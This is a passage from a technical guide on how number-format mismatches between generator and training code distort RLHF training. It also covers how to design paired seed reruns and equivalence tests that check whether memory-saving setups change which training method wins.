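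RLOO lost more because this trainer treated a whole response as one action and clipped the product of its token ratios. If each token's log-ratio has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.051, the total error over a 50-token summary has a standard deviation of 0.051 × √50, or about 0.36. About 57% of responses would then have a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio is above 1.2 and the advantage is positive, or below 0.8 and the advantage is negative, so about 29% of responses would lose their gradient. This is within the range that Hugging Face observed. With the fp16 error of 0.004, almost no responses would lose it.

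The post also gives a ratio of 12.19 for one whole response in bf16, but this comes from a counting mistake. The generating side's sum includes a tenth token that the training side's sum lacks. Over the nine tokens they share, the ratio is about 0.98. It therefore makes sense to compare the token counts on each side before attributing a very large ratio to the number format.

A number format can thus hurt one method more than another. RLOO still reached competitive win rates, but a comparison with PPO in bf16 would partly have measured how well each method tolerates rounding. DPO avoids this problem because its loss contains no ratio between probabilities from the generation code and the training code. A bf16 experiment that finds DPO ahead of RLOO would have to rule out rounding as the cause.

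Many training programs hide disagreement between the generator and the training code. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) point out in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that the ratio starts at exactly 1 when the training code computes both of its probabilities, even if the generator would have given different values. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation says that the ratio is 1 in the default setting, with one gradient step per batch, and lists a metric for the share of responses clipped. Any clipping in that setting means there is a fault, but its absence doesn't prove that the generator and the training code agree. Testing for agreement requires the log-probabilities that the generator recorded.

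Some mismatches don't come from rounding. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) list several in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, changes the distribution the response is drawn from. Converting the response to text and back can split it into different tokens. Temperature is another likely cause on the TL;DR task, because the published recipe samples at 0.7. If the model chooses between two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.95 at that temperature. Training code that doesn't divide the logits by 0.7 would give 0.88, so the ratio would be 0.93 in any number format.

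### A 32-bit run that failed to learn

Increasing precision only on the training side can make things worse. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues found this while testing a new GRPO trainer at Hugging Face (*Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a reward equal to minus the number of tokens in the response. The best policy ends the response immediately, so a working setup should learn it within 100 steps.

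| Stored weights | Training arithmetic | Generation | Learning rate | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| fp32 | fp32 | fp32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| fp16 | fp16 | fp16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

The run in the second row failed even though it trained wholly in 32 bits. The run in the first row used coarser arithmetic but converged because its training arithmetic matched the generator's. The library's older GRPO trainer gave the same pattern, so the new code did not cause the failure. The run in the fifth row also had matching arithmetic but failed, probably because bf16 storage erased its updates, as explained below.

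To find the cause, Dirhoussi and colleagues ran an extra bf16 forward pass at each step and used it to split the log-ratio into two parts:

$$\log \rho_t = \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{bf16}}_{\text{now}}(y_t) - \log \pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}_{\alpha_t\ \text{(policy change)}} + \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{now}}(y_t) - \log \pi^{\text{bf16}}_{\text{now}}(y_t)}_{\beta_t\ \text{(precision gap)}}$$

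The first part measures, in bf16, how far the policy has moved since it generated the response. It also includes any small difference between the two programs' bf16 calculations. The second part, β, compares two number formats on the same weights, so it doesn't reflect any learning. With bf16 training arithmetic, β was exactly zero at all 100 steps. With 32-bit arithmetic, its average size was 0.076, and it reached 3.05 for some tokens.

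A gap of 0.25 is enough to cause clipping before the policy has moved. In that case, α is 0 and the ratio is e^0.25, or about 1.28, which is above the clipping threshold of 1.2. A token with a positive advantage then gets no gradient, as if training had already raised its probability by 28%. Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. At step 3, when the policy had barely changed, the failing run clipped 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the matched run.

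They then changed the failing run in several ways, while keeping its 32-bit gradients.

| Change to the failing run | Precision gap still in the ratio? | Converged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Fix the ratio at 1 | No | Yes |
| Compute the ratio from the extra bf16 pass | No | Yes |
| Widen the clipping range from 0.2 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Use the clipped ratio only as a fixed weight, so that clipping cannot zero the gradient | Yes | Yes |

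These results rule out two other explanations. The first is that 32-bit gradients point in a direction that doesn't help a model running in bf16. Both runs with the gap removed used 32-bit gradients, and each step improved the bf16 policy 16 to 19 times as much as in the failing run. The second is that the gap, which was slightly correlated with positive advantages, gave tokens with those advantages too much weight. Dirhoussi and colleagues reject this partly because the average token weight was similar in the failing run (−0.238) and the matched run (−0.258). The run with the wider clipping range is stronger evidence, because it kept the gap and all the reweighting it caused, and still converged.

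The first gradient analysis missed the problem because it left out clipping. Without clipping, the failing run's gradient pointed almost the same way as a clean one, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The similarity was between 0.55 and 0.73 for the gradient that the optimizer received. A numerical check should therefore use the full training loss, including clipping.

The gap also grew during training. It changed the ratio by more than 10% for only 1.7% of tokens at step 0, but for 25.9% by step 50. This is partly because the model's weights start out as exact bf16 numbers, so rounding them to bf16 loses nothing at first. As training moves the 32-bit copies away from these values, rounding changes them more. A ratio test before training may therefore understate this fault.

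Dirhoussi and colleagues' first recommendation is fp16 for both training and generation. Their default is bf16 arithmetic for both, with weights stored in 32 bits. Disabling clipping adds no overhead, but they warn that it could make training unstable on harder tasks. The last change in the table was the least stable. At the end of training, KL from the policy that generated the responses was as high as 15.9 in one version, compared with 0.53 in the matched run.

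This toy task used one small model and a reward computed by counting tokens, so it doesn't show how often the same combination would fail on TL;DR. The TL;DR learning rate of 0.000003 also lies between the rate at which the mismatched run failed and the rate at which it converged, so the table doesn't predict the outcome there.

Even so, the result shows that a reference run can be faulty. A researcher might train the reference entirely in 32 bits to be safe but leave the generator in bf16. If that run fails to learn, a memory-reduced run with matching formats will beat it, and the memory saving will appear to help. The reference should use 32-bit master weights and the same arithmetic for training and generation.

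### Updates that disappear in bf16 storage

The fifth row's failure follows from how far apart bf16 numbers are. With seven fraction bits, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. For a weight w between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the spacing is 2^(e−7), and rounding erases any update smaller than half of it:

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{e-8}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{|w|}{512} < 2^{e-8} \le \frac{|w|}{256}$$

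Adam usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, which is 0.000003 for TL;DR. A single update of that size leaves weights above a certain threshold unchanged, and the limits of |w|/256 and |w|/512 put this threshold between 0.0008 and 0.0015. Because the spacing doubles at each power of two, the exact threshold is the only power of two in that range, 2^−10, or about 0.001.

Without a 32-bit master copy, the next update starts from the same rounded weight and disappears too, so a thousand identical updates change nothing. A master copy accumulates the updates, so a weight of 0.02 rounds to the next bf16 value after about 20 updates in the same direction, a total change of about 0.00006.

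The table applies this to the rows from Dirhoussi and colleagues' study that stored weights in 16 bits. It assumes that every update is as large as the learning rate and that weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, which only roughly approximates a real model.

| Storage | Learning rate | Largest weight one update can move | Share of weights below it | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
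| bf16 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 2% | No |
| bf16 | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 4% | Not tested |
| bf16 | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 15% | Yes |
| fp16 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 15% | Yes |

The two settings that converged let about the same share of weights change, which is consistent with the idea that lost updates caused the failure. This isn't proof, because a higher learning rate also makes each update larger.

Lost updates could also bias a comparison between adapters and full training. Researchers usually train adapters at about ten times the full-training learning rate, and one of the two adapter matrices starts at zero, where bf16 values are very close together. Rounding to bf16 therefore erases fewer of an adapter's updates. If neither run keeps a master copy of its weights, the adapter could perform better for this reason alone.

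A master copy doesn't remove the problem completely, because the generator usually receives a bf16 copy of it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.000001 and found that only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in this bf16 copy changed at each step. They estimate that the generator ran 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. The ordinary ratio test didn't detect this lag. With training arithmetic also in bf16, the training code rounded the master weights to the same values that the generator held, so the average log-ratio stayed near 0.01. The log-ratio between the unrounded master weights and the generator's copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. This is a criticism of the matched bf16 setup that Dirhoussi and colleagues recommend by default, because that setup makes the training code agree with an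 out-of-date generator.

To fix this, Gao and Gao round randomly when copying the weights, so that a weight a quarter of the way from one bf16 value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, and they compute the loss on that same copy. Across 25 pairs of runs, their method finished more than one point ahead in 18, within one point in 6 and behind in 1. This is early evidence, because their models had at most 4 billion parameters and many settings had a single seed. In one run, the generator's copy solved 59.8% of a set of coding problems, while the 32-bit master weights saved at the same step solved 9.1%. A researcher should therefore evaluate the copy that generated the training responses, in the same format.

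### Fp16, importance weights and the replies

Matching formats still leaves the rounding differences between two programs that both run in bf16. Before Qi and colleagues' 2025 paper, the usual remedy was an importance weight, which corrects for the generator drawing some tokens too often or too rarely. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training code gives it 0.05, the token appears twice as often as it should, so the correction halves its gradient. Rare tokens can get enormous weights, so truncated importance sampling caps them:

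$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ C\right)$$

With a cap of C = 3, a token with probabilities of 0.05 in training and 0.01 in generation gets a weight of 3 instead of 5. A masked version drops anything with a ratio above the cap, so this token's weight would be 0. Both versions can also use one ratio for the whole response. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing implementations add about 25% to training computation.

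They argue it's better to reduce the rounding itself by using fp16. To test this, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on them. In bf16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncated weights for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. Masked weights for whole responses prevented it, but training was slow and reached only 95%. In fp16, training reached 99%, and the algorithms performed almost identically.

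The last result matters most for anyone comparing methods, because the ranking in bf16 mainly reflected how well each algorithm handled rounding error, and it almost disappeared in fp16. Adapters didn't prevent the problem. In Qi and colleagues' adapter experiment, the bf16 run collapsed after about 600 steps, while the fp16 run stayed stable.

Other groups confirm that fp16 brings the two programs into closer agreement, but not that it always improves the outcome. *Relax* (2026), which describes another RL training system, reports that fp16 cut the average log-probability difference on a 4B model from 0.0122 to 0.0016. Rewards rose sooner in fp16, but the final rewards were nearly the same. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching to fp16 and correcting a mixed-precision setting changed a run's entropy from collapsing to rising rapidly. Because that run combined both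 changes, fp16 may not be the whole cause.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, challenge the claim that precision is the root cause. Fp16 did not prevent collapse in their experiments on Qwen3 models. Of the importance weights they tried, only truncated per-token weights prevented it, although this correction was among those that failed for Qi and colleagues. The mismatch also grew as training became unstable, and a lower learning rate kept it small. They conclude that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the model's weights as well as on the number format. Gao and Gao reply that a lower learning rate also causes more lost updates, so the generator falls further behind even though the ordinary ratio looks better.

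*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by using a generator whose log-probabilities match the training code's exactly. On a 30B model, the run with vLLM improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With the exact generator, the reward rose to 0.75. Numerical disagreement was the only intended difference between the runs, so it can cause a collapse by itself.

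Generation and training don't have to agree exactly. Ke and colleagues trained a 1.5B model in bf16, running the same operations either compiled or uncompiled. Runs were stable when generation and training used the same mode and collapsed when they didn't. They then changed only where the training code rounded intermediate results in the part of the model that encodes token positions. This stabilized all four models they tested, even though it reduced the average mismatch on one of them by just 3.4%. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse.

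The largest per-token differences in probability are worth checking as well as the average. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to a few tokens, sometimes only one, whose probability was above 0.4 in the generator but about 0.01 in the training code. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001, so an average would have hidden the problem.

Most of this work trains models on mathematics or logic problems, where responses are much longer than a 50-token summary, so training on TL;DR is probably less vulnerable to collapse. But Hugging Face's RLOO result shows that short summaries can still lose much of their gradient.

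### A checklist for both configurations

A researcher should run these checks on the reference and the memory-reduced setup, in this order.

1. Record the format of the stored weights, master weights, training arithmetic and generator. Read the formats from the loaded model, because a library default can override a setting in the script.
2. Turn off dropout and generate a few hundred responses at the training temperature, without top-p sampling. Save the token numbers and the generator's log-probabilities.
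3. Score the same tokens with the training code, with both programs wholly in 32 bits. The ratios should differ from 1 by only about 0.00001. A much larger difference points to misaligned tokens, a wrong temperature or another bug.
4. Repeat the test in the formats that the experiment will use. Record the spread, the largest difference and the share of ratios outside the clipping range, for single tokens and for whole responses if any method clips those.
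5. Compare the policy with the starting policy. KL should be zero, including with a new adapter. If it isn't, the two models may be running in different formats.
6. Take one optimizer step on a spare copy of the model, then count the weights that changed in the master copy and in the generator's copy. If there is no master copy, count the changes in the stored weights.
7. Train for 50 to 100 steps, update the generator and repeat the fourth check. Then score some responses with the unrounded master weights in 32-bit arithmetic, to see how far the generator has fallen behind.

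If the 32-bit test passes but the test in the experiment's own formats fails, the first repair to try is using the same arithmetic for training and generation, and the second is using fp16 for both. An importance weight changes the training method, so a researcher who adds one should use it in both configurations. There is no agreed limit for a safe mismatch, but a practical rule is to investigate whenever the memory-reduced setup shows a clearly wider spread than the reference, or clips one method much more than another.

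A setup can pass every check and still give the wrong comparison. A new adapter leaves the model's output unchanged, so it passes the ratio test even if its rank is too low to learn the behavior that one of the methods trains. The checks also don't test whether the reward model is accurate or whether each method has a suitable learning rate. A short trial can miss a late failure. For example, the 30B run with vLLM improved for about 280 steps before its reward began to fall.

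## Designing paired reruns: cells, seeds and margins

A researcher can test directly whether a memory-reduced setup favours the wrong method by repeating the comparison without the memory savings. In the smallest useful version, the researcher trains methods A and B in both the memory-reduced and the reference configuration. This gives four cells, one for each combination of method and configuration, and the researcher trains each cell several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training data, the initial values of any new weights and the responses that the policy samples.

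### Four cells and one interaction

The quantity to estimate is the interaction, the change in the method effect A − B between the two configurations:

$$I = (A - B)_{\text{reduced}} - (A - B)_{\text{reference}}$$

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, though for supervised training rather than RLHF. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One method taught it to write only the verdict, and the other to add a one-sentence reason afterward. They tested each method both by training adapters and by training all parameters, using 9 seeds in each cell with a reason and 15 in each of the others.

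| Accuracy | Adapters | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| Verdict only | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Method effect | +4.0 points | +1.3 points |

Adding a reason helped in both configurations, but the gain was about three times as large with adapters (4.0 points versus 1.3). The interaction is therefore +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.6. Alderete and colleagues call this moderate evidence, partly because the interval excluded zero only at the end of training.

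The same table shows how skipping cells can mislead. A researcher who ran only the verdict-and-reason method in both configurations would have found 82.7% and 82.6% and concluded that adapters made no difference. Filling a missing cell with a published score is little better, because the effects of another laboratory's judge, prompts and code are then mixed into the measured interaction.

### Two savings make eight cells

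Many memory-reduced runs use both adapters and quantization. Turning each on or off gives four configurations, and testing two methods in each configuration makes eight cells. The method effects below are invented to show two different faults that look the same if the researcher skips one configuration.

| Adapters | Quantization | Effect if quantization is the cause | Effect if only the combination is harmful |
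|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | +5 | +5 |
| On | Off | +5 | +5 |
| Off | On | −2 | +5 |
| On | On | −2 | −2 |

Only the third row distinguishes the two faults. Comparing the last row with the first removes both savings at once and gives an interaction of −7 in either case, so it doesn't identify the cause. It can also hide two errors that cancel. If adapters raise the method effect by 3 points and quantization lowers it by 3, the combined interaction is zero, and a later project that keeps only the adapters will measure an effect 3 points too high.

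Removing adapters and quantization together is still the sensible first step, because it tests the setup the researcher used and needs only four cells. If the effect changes, the researcher can add the intermediate configurations to find out why. If the quantized weights are frozen 4-bit numbers, the researcher can't test quantization without adapters, because the steps between 4-bit values are far too coarse for ordinary updates. The three remaining configurations (reference, adapters only, and adapters with quantization) separate the effect of adapters from the further effect of quantizing the frozen weights.

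Running all eight cells uses the computation well because every run contributes to the estimates for both savings. With the same number of seeds per cell, the standard error of the average interaction due to each saving is about 30% smaller than in a four-cell experiment. The average is meaningful only if the two savings act independently, and the test of that independence has a standard error about 40% larger than that of the four-cell interaction.

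### Which comparisons to rerun first

A paper with five methods has ten pairwise comparisons, and few researchers have the resources to repeat them all, so the comparison in the paper's main claim should come first. If the main claim in the abstract is that a new method beats PPO, those two methods need reference runs before a minor variant in an appendix does.

Small effects are the easiest to reverse. An interaction of −3 points turns a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1, but only reduces a lead of 8 to 5. Small effects also take the most compute to check, so for a lead of a point or less it's often better to report that the experiment can't separate the methods.

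The next priority is any comparison where a memory saving affects something only one method depends on. In Hugging Face's trainer, RLOO lost much more of its gradient to bf16 rounding than PPO did, so a bf16 comparison of the two is an obvious candidate. Sharing frozen weights between the policy and the value model can hurt PPO but not GRPO, which has no value model.

Such reasoning helps decide the order of the reruns but can't replace them. Alderete and colleagues predicted that adapters would fall further behind full training as the training target became more demanding, but the gap closed at the most demanding target.

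A researcher who chose the comparison because of its original scores should also repeat the memory-reduced cells with new seeds. The largest lead among ten comparisons is probably large partly by luck. Reusing the original runs would make the lead appear to shrink in the reference configuration even if the memory reduction had no effect.

### How many seeds the interaction needs

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, the mean of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction combines four independent means, so the variances add:

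$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With σ = 2 points, the standard error is 4/√n for n seeds per cell. Four seeds per cell, or 16 runs, give a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. This interval uses the normal multiplier of 1.96, which assumes that σ is known. Estimating σ from the 16 runs raises the multiplier to 2.18 and widens the interval to ±4.4 points. With fewer runs the multiplier rises quickly, reaching 4.30 for the mean of three runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this value to compare language-model designs with three seeds each.

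Four seeds are enough to confirm the sign of a large effect. Within one configuration, the method effect has a standard error of σ√(2/n), or 1.4 points here. An observed lead of 8 points then has a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 11.5, even with the wider multiplier for eight runs. If both configurations show such a lead, 16 runs have confirmed that the effect has the same sign in both. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports only three seeds per method, and the worst run of one method beat the best run of the other by 4.4 points on the paper's main measure. If two methods had the same score distribution, whatever its shape, all the runs of one would beat all the runs of the other one time in ten with three runs each, and one time in 35 with four each.

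The table gives the number of seeds needed per cell for an 80% chance of success. Δ is the true effect and δ is the margin. The formulas use the normal approximation, so the smallest seed counts are slightly too low.

| Aim | Seeds per cell | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a method effect of 4 points | 15.7σ²/Δ² | 4 | 25 |
| Detect a method effect of 2 points | 15.7σ²/Δ² | 16 | 99 |
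| Detect an interaction of 4 points | 31.4σ²/Δ² | 8 | 50 |
| Detect an interaction of 2 points | 31.4σ²/Δ² | 32 | 197 |
| Show that the interaction is within ±4 points | 34.3σ²/δ² | 9 | 54 |
| Show that the interaction is within ±2 points | 34.3σ²/δ² | 35 | 215 |

The last column uses a standard deviation of about 5 points, which Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* for RL runs on one or a few GPUs. Using the smaller value for TL;DR would require measuring it first, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate. Even if two configurations have the same true standard deviation, the estimates from four runs of each will differ by a factor of three or more about one time in ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that the variance is low.

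Published comparisons rarely use this many runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites recent pretraining comparisons at 1B to 8B parameters that trained each method once. Studies of RL on games also tend to use too few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs. Their analysis suggests that the published ranking of one pair of algorithms may be backwards. Estimating an algorithm's median score precisely took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly thought sufficient.

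The method for calculating the interval also matters. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times, but found its intervals too narrow with three runs. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a method that makes almost no assumptions needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference that the bootstrap detected with 30. The ordinary t interval is a reasonable choice for three to five seeds per cell with no failed runs.

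### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

Suppose four seeds per cell give an interaction of +1 point with a standard error of 2. The 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 4.9, so the interaction is not significantly different from zero, but the data are also compatible with a distortion of 4 points. The result therefore doesn't show that the memory saving is harmless. Running fewer seeds makes a non-significant result more likely, so if non-significance counted as agreement, a weaker experiment would be more likely to pass.

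This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the evidence was a non-significant result. The alternative comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter, and runs two one-sided tests. One tries to reject I ≤ −δ and the other I ≥ δ:

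$$\frac{I + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}(I)} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{I - \delta}{\mathrm{SE}(I)} < -1.645$$

If both succeed, the interaction is within the margin, with a 5% risk of error. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −δ and δ. Here are four invented results with σ = 2 and a margin of ±2 points:

| Seeds per cell | Observed I | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
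|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Undetermined |
| 4 | −7.0 | −10.9 to −3.1 | −10.3 to −3.7 | The saving changed the method effect |
| 35 | +0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 1.6 | Equivalent |
| 100 | +1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real change, but too small to matter |

With four seeds per cell, the 90% interval is ±3.3 points, which is too wide to show equivalence even if the observed interaction is exactly zero. Showing equivalence requires at least 11 seeds per cell. With 35, the interval is ±1.1 points, so the observed interaction must fall within 0.9 points of zero. This happens about 80% of the time if the true interaction is zero, which is the basis for the figure of 140 runs. If the true interaction is 1 point, it happens only about 43% of the time.

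If a researcher only needs to rule out that the saving inflated A's lead, a single one-sided test with 25 seeds per cell, or 100 runs, is enough. Most single-GPU projects can't complete that many runs either, so they can usually report only a bound, such as "the saving changed the method effect by less than 5 points".

Verma retracted a claim of equivalence for this reason. An early run had suggested that 4-bit training matched bf16 in quality, but the claim rested on one seed and did not hold up when he checked it against the number of seeds required.

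### Fixing the margin in advance

The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because the verdict depends on it. In their main comparison, Alderete and colleagues found that full training beat adapters by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. They had set the margin at ±2 points, so the result was inconclusive. The same interval would have counted as equivalent at ±3 points and as not equivalent at ±1. They recorded a cryptographic hash of each analysis plan before starting the runs it covered, so that any change to the plan could be detected, and listed later corrections separately.

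Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests setting the margin to the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. For a memory-saving check, the claimed method effect is a better basis. If A leads by 8 points in the memory-reduced runs, passing with a margin of ±4 means that at least half of the lead survives at full precision. This treats the 8 points as exact, so the lead's own interval matters too. With σ = 2, a margin of ±4 requires 9 seeds per cell, or 36 runs. A claim of 4 points would need a margin of ±2 and four times as many runs.

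The plan should also fix the number of seeds, the primary score, the checkpoint to evaluate and the rule for a failed run. Adding seeds until the interval looks favourable invalidates the error rates, and so does reporting only the clearest of many comparisons. Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

### Sharing seeds and prompts between cells

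Using the same seeds in all four cells can reduce the noise in the interaction estimate. If a seed produces an unlucky data order that lowers every cell's score by 2 points, the drop cancels in the interaction. If the scores of cells that share a seed have correlation r, the variance of the estimate becomes 4σ²(1 − r)/n. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of seeds needed for a precision of ±2 points from 35 to 18.

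The correlation between runs that share a seed may be close to zero. In Alderete and colleagues' main comparison it was −0.36 over 15 seeds, so pairing widened the interval slightly. Identical seeds don't guarantee identical runs, because GPU operations can vary between runs, as Agarwal and colleagues note. In RLHF, two policies also start to write different responses after the first few updates, so they then train on different data. Pairing also leaves fewer numbers to estimate the noise from. With four seeds, the correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before the paired interval becomes narrower.

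Sharing the earlier models is more promising. A researcher can use the first of Huang and colleagues' four pairs of supervised and reward models in all four cells, then the second pair, and so on, so that an unusually weak reward model affects every cell in its group. Using a single pair throughout would be simpler, but the conclusion might then hold only for that reward model. Cells also need to share machines. Alderete and colleagues assigned runs to machines by seed instead of by cell, so that a difference in hardware wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between configurations.

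Judging all cells on the same prompts also helps, because a difficult post lowers every cell's score. But more prompts cannot replace more seeds. Suppose a researcher trains each cell once and judges it on 6,000 prompts. Treating the prompts as the only source of error gives the interaction a standard error of about 1.3 points, but this applies only to the four models trained. A comparison of the methods also has to include variation between seeds, and a seed standard deviation of 2 points raises the standard error to 4.2. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one adapter recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

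Using too few prompts also wastes training runs. If each run has its own random sample of 600 prompts, showing equivalence within ±2 points takes 70 seeds per cell, compared with 38 for samples of 6,000. Judging is usually much cheaper than training, so it makes sense to use the larger sample.

Verma points out that the spread between checkpoints of a single run is not a substitute for the spread between seeds. One run is enough to measure quantities that barely depend on the seed, such as speed, and should be enough for peak memory too.

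### Failed runs and uneven scores

These formulas assume that scores cluster around one value. At 1B on TL;DR, where about half of the published reference runs failed, scores may form two clusters instead. If half the runs score 60% and half score 15%, the mean is 37.5%, which is far from every run's score. The standard deviation is 22.5 points, so with four seeds per cell the margin on the interaction is ±44 points.

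When some runs fail, the researcher should report the share that failed and, separately, the scores of the runs that succeeded. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* does this for one setting, giving the mean of two seeds and stating that the third diverged. The researcher has to define failure first, for example as a KL above 40 or a win rate below 20%. Alderete and colleagues used such a rule to exclude one seed from both of their verdict-and-reason cells, because more than 1% of its outputs had reached the length limit.

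Comparing scores from only the successful runs can mislead if a memory-saving method affects which runs succeed. For example, an adapter that turns failures into mediocre successes would lower the average score of successful runs while making training more reliable. Failure rates are also hard to compare with few runs. If two configurations have four runs each and two of the eight runs fail, both failures will be in the same configuration 43% of the time by chance.

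Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, as a summary that resists outliers. It suits their setting of many games, but with four runs of one task it drops the best and the worst, so it would hide a single collapsed run. They also recommend showing the distribution of all scores, which works better here and, with four seeds, can simply mean printing every score.

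Scores can also vary more in one cell than in another even when no run fails. With Alderete and colleagues' original learning rates, the standard deviation in the main comparison was 2.0 points for adapters and 0.4 for full training. With 15 runs each, the standard error of the difference was 0.52. Using 25 of the 30 runs for adapters would have reduced it to 0.43. Verma also found unequal spread, with seed scores about a third as variable in 4-bit training as in bf16. If pilot runs show such a gap, a researcher can give the noisier cells more seeds and use Welch's t interval, which doesn't assume equal variances.

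### When the reference run is out of reach

Many researchers can't train a 6.9B reference run on their own hardware. There are three partial substitutes, and each adds an assumption.

A researcher who uses a smaller reference run has to train all four cells at the smaller size, because comparing a memory-reduced 7B model with a 1B reference would mix the effects of the saving and of size. This approach relies on the assumption that the interaction is the same at both sizes. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* relied on a similar assumption when it repeated its runs with new seeds only in a small setting, because doing so at every scale would have cost too much. The assumption can fail, as Santacroce and colleagues' reversal between 1.3B and 7B suggests. The saving also changes with size. A rank-16 adapter has 1.6% as many parameters as a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix but 0.8% as many as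 a 4,096 by 4,096 one. Testing two smaller sizes would at least show whether the interaction grows between them.

A shorter run at full size works only if the interaction appears early. In Alderete and colleagues' study it grew during training, from 1.4 points after 4,000 examples to 2.4 after 12,000 and 2.7 after all 29,095. Stopping after 4,000 would have given the right sign but only about half the final size. The shortened run should follow the full-length learning-rate schedule and stop partway. On TL;DR the rate falls linearly to the end of training, so compressing the schedule into fewer steps would change the experiment. A short run would also miss a late collapse.

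Renting hardware for a few full-size reference runs avoids both of these assumptions but leaves too few runs to estimate their spread. The researcher has to estimate σ from the memory-reduced runs instead, although the spreads in Alderete and colleagues' study differed fivefold. If σ is 2 in every cell, eight seeds in each memory-reduced cell and one in each reference cell give an interval of ±5.9 points. A second seed in each reference cell narrows it to ±4.4. That is narrow enough to detect a reversal like the −7 in the example with two savings, but not a distortion of 2 or 3 points.

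A large experiment on a small model can be cheap. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on 109 hours of rented consumer GPUs for their pilots, main experiment and all follow-ups. RLHF on a 1B model costs far more per run because the policy generates a million responses. Still, a researcher could run many seeds at a small size to measure the interaction closely, and rent GPUs for one or two pairs at the target size to check that nothing has changed drastically.

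## Rerunning a comparison without adapters

Adapters can change which method wins an RL comparison because they limit what a model can learn, need a higher learning rate than full training, and slow the policy's drift from the starting policy. Most published studies find that RL works about as well with adapters as without, but they usually test one method at a time, so they don't measure differences between methods. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on each of three reward signals, with and without adapters. The three signals led to different scores when all parameters were trained, but the scores tied when adapters were used. An untuned learning rate may explain the tie, so a rerun has to tune each configuration before comparing them.

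### How adapters can favour one method

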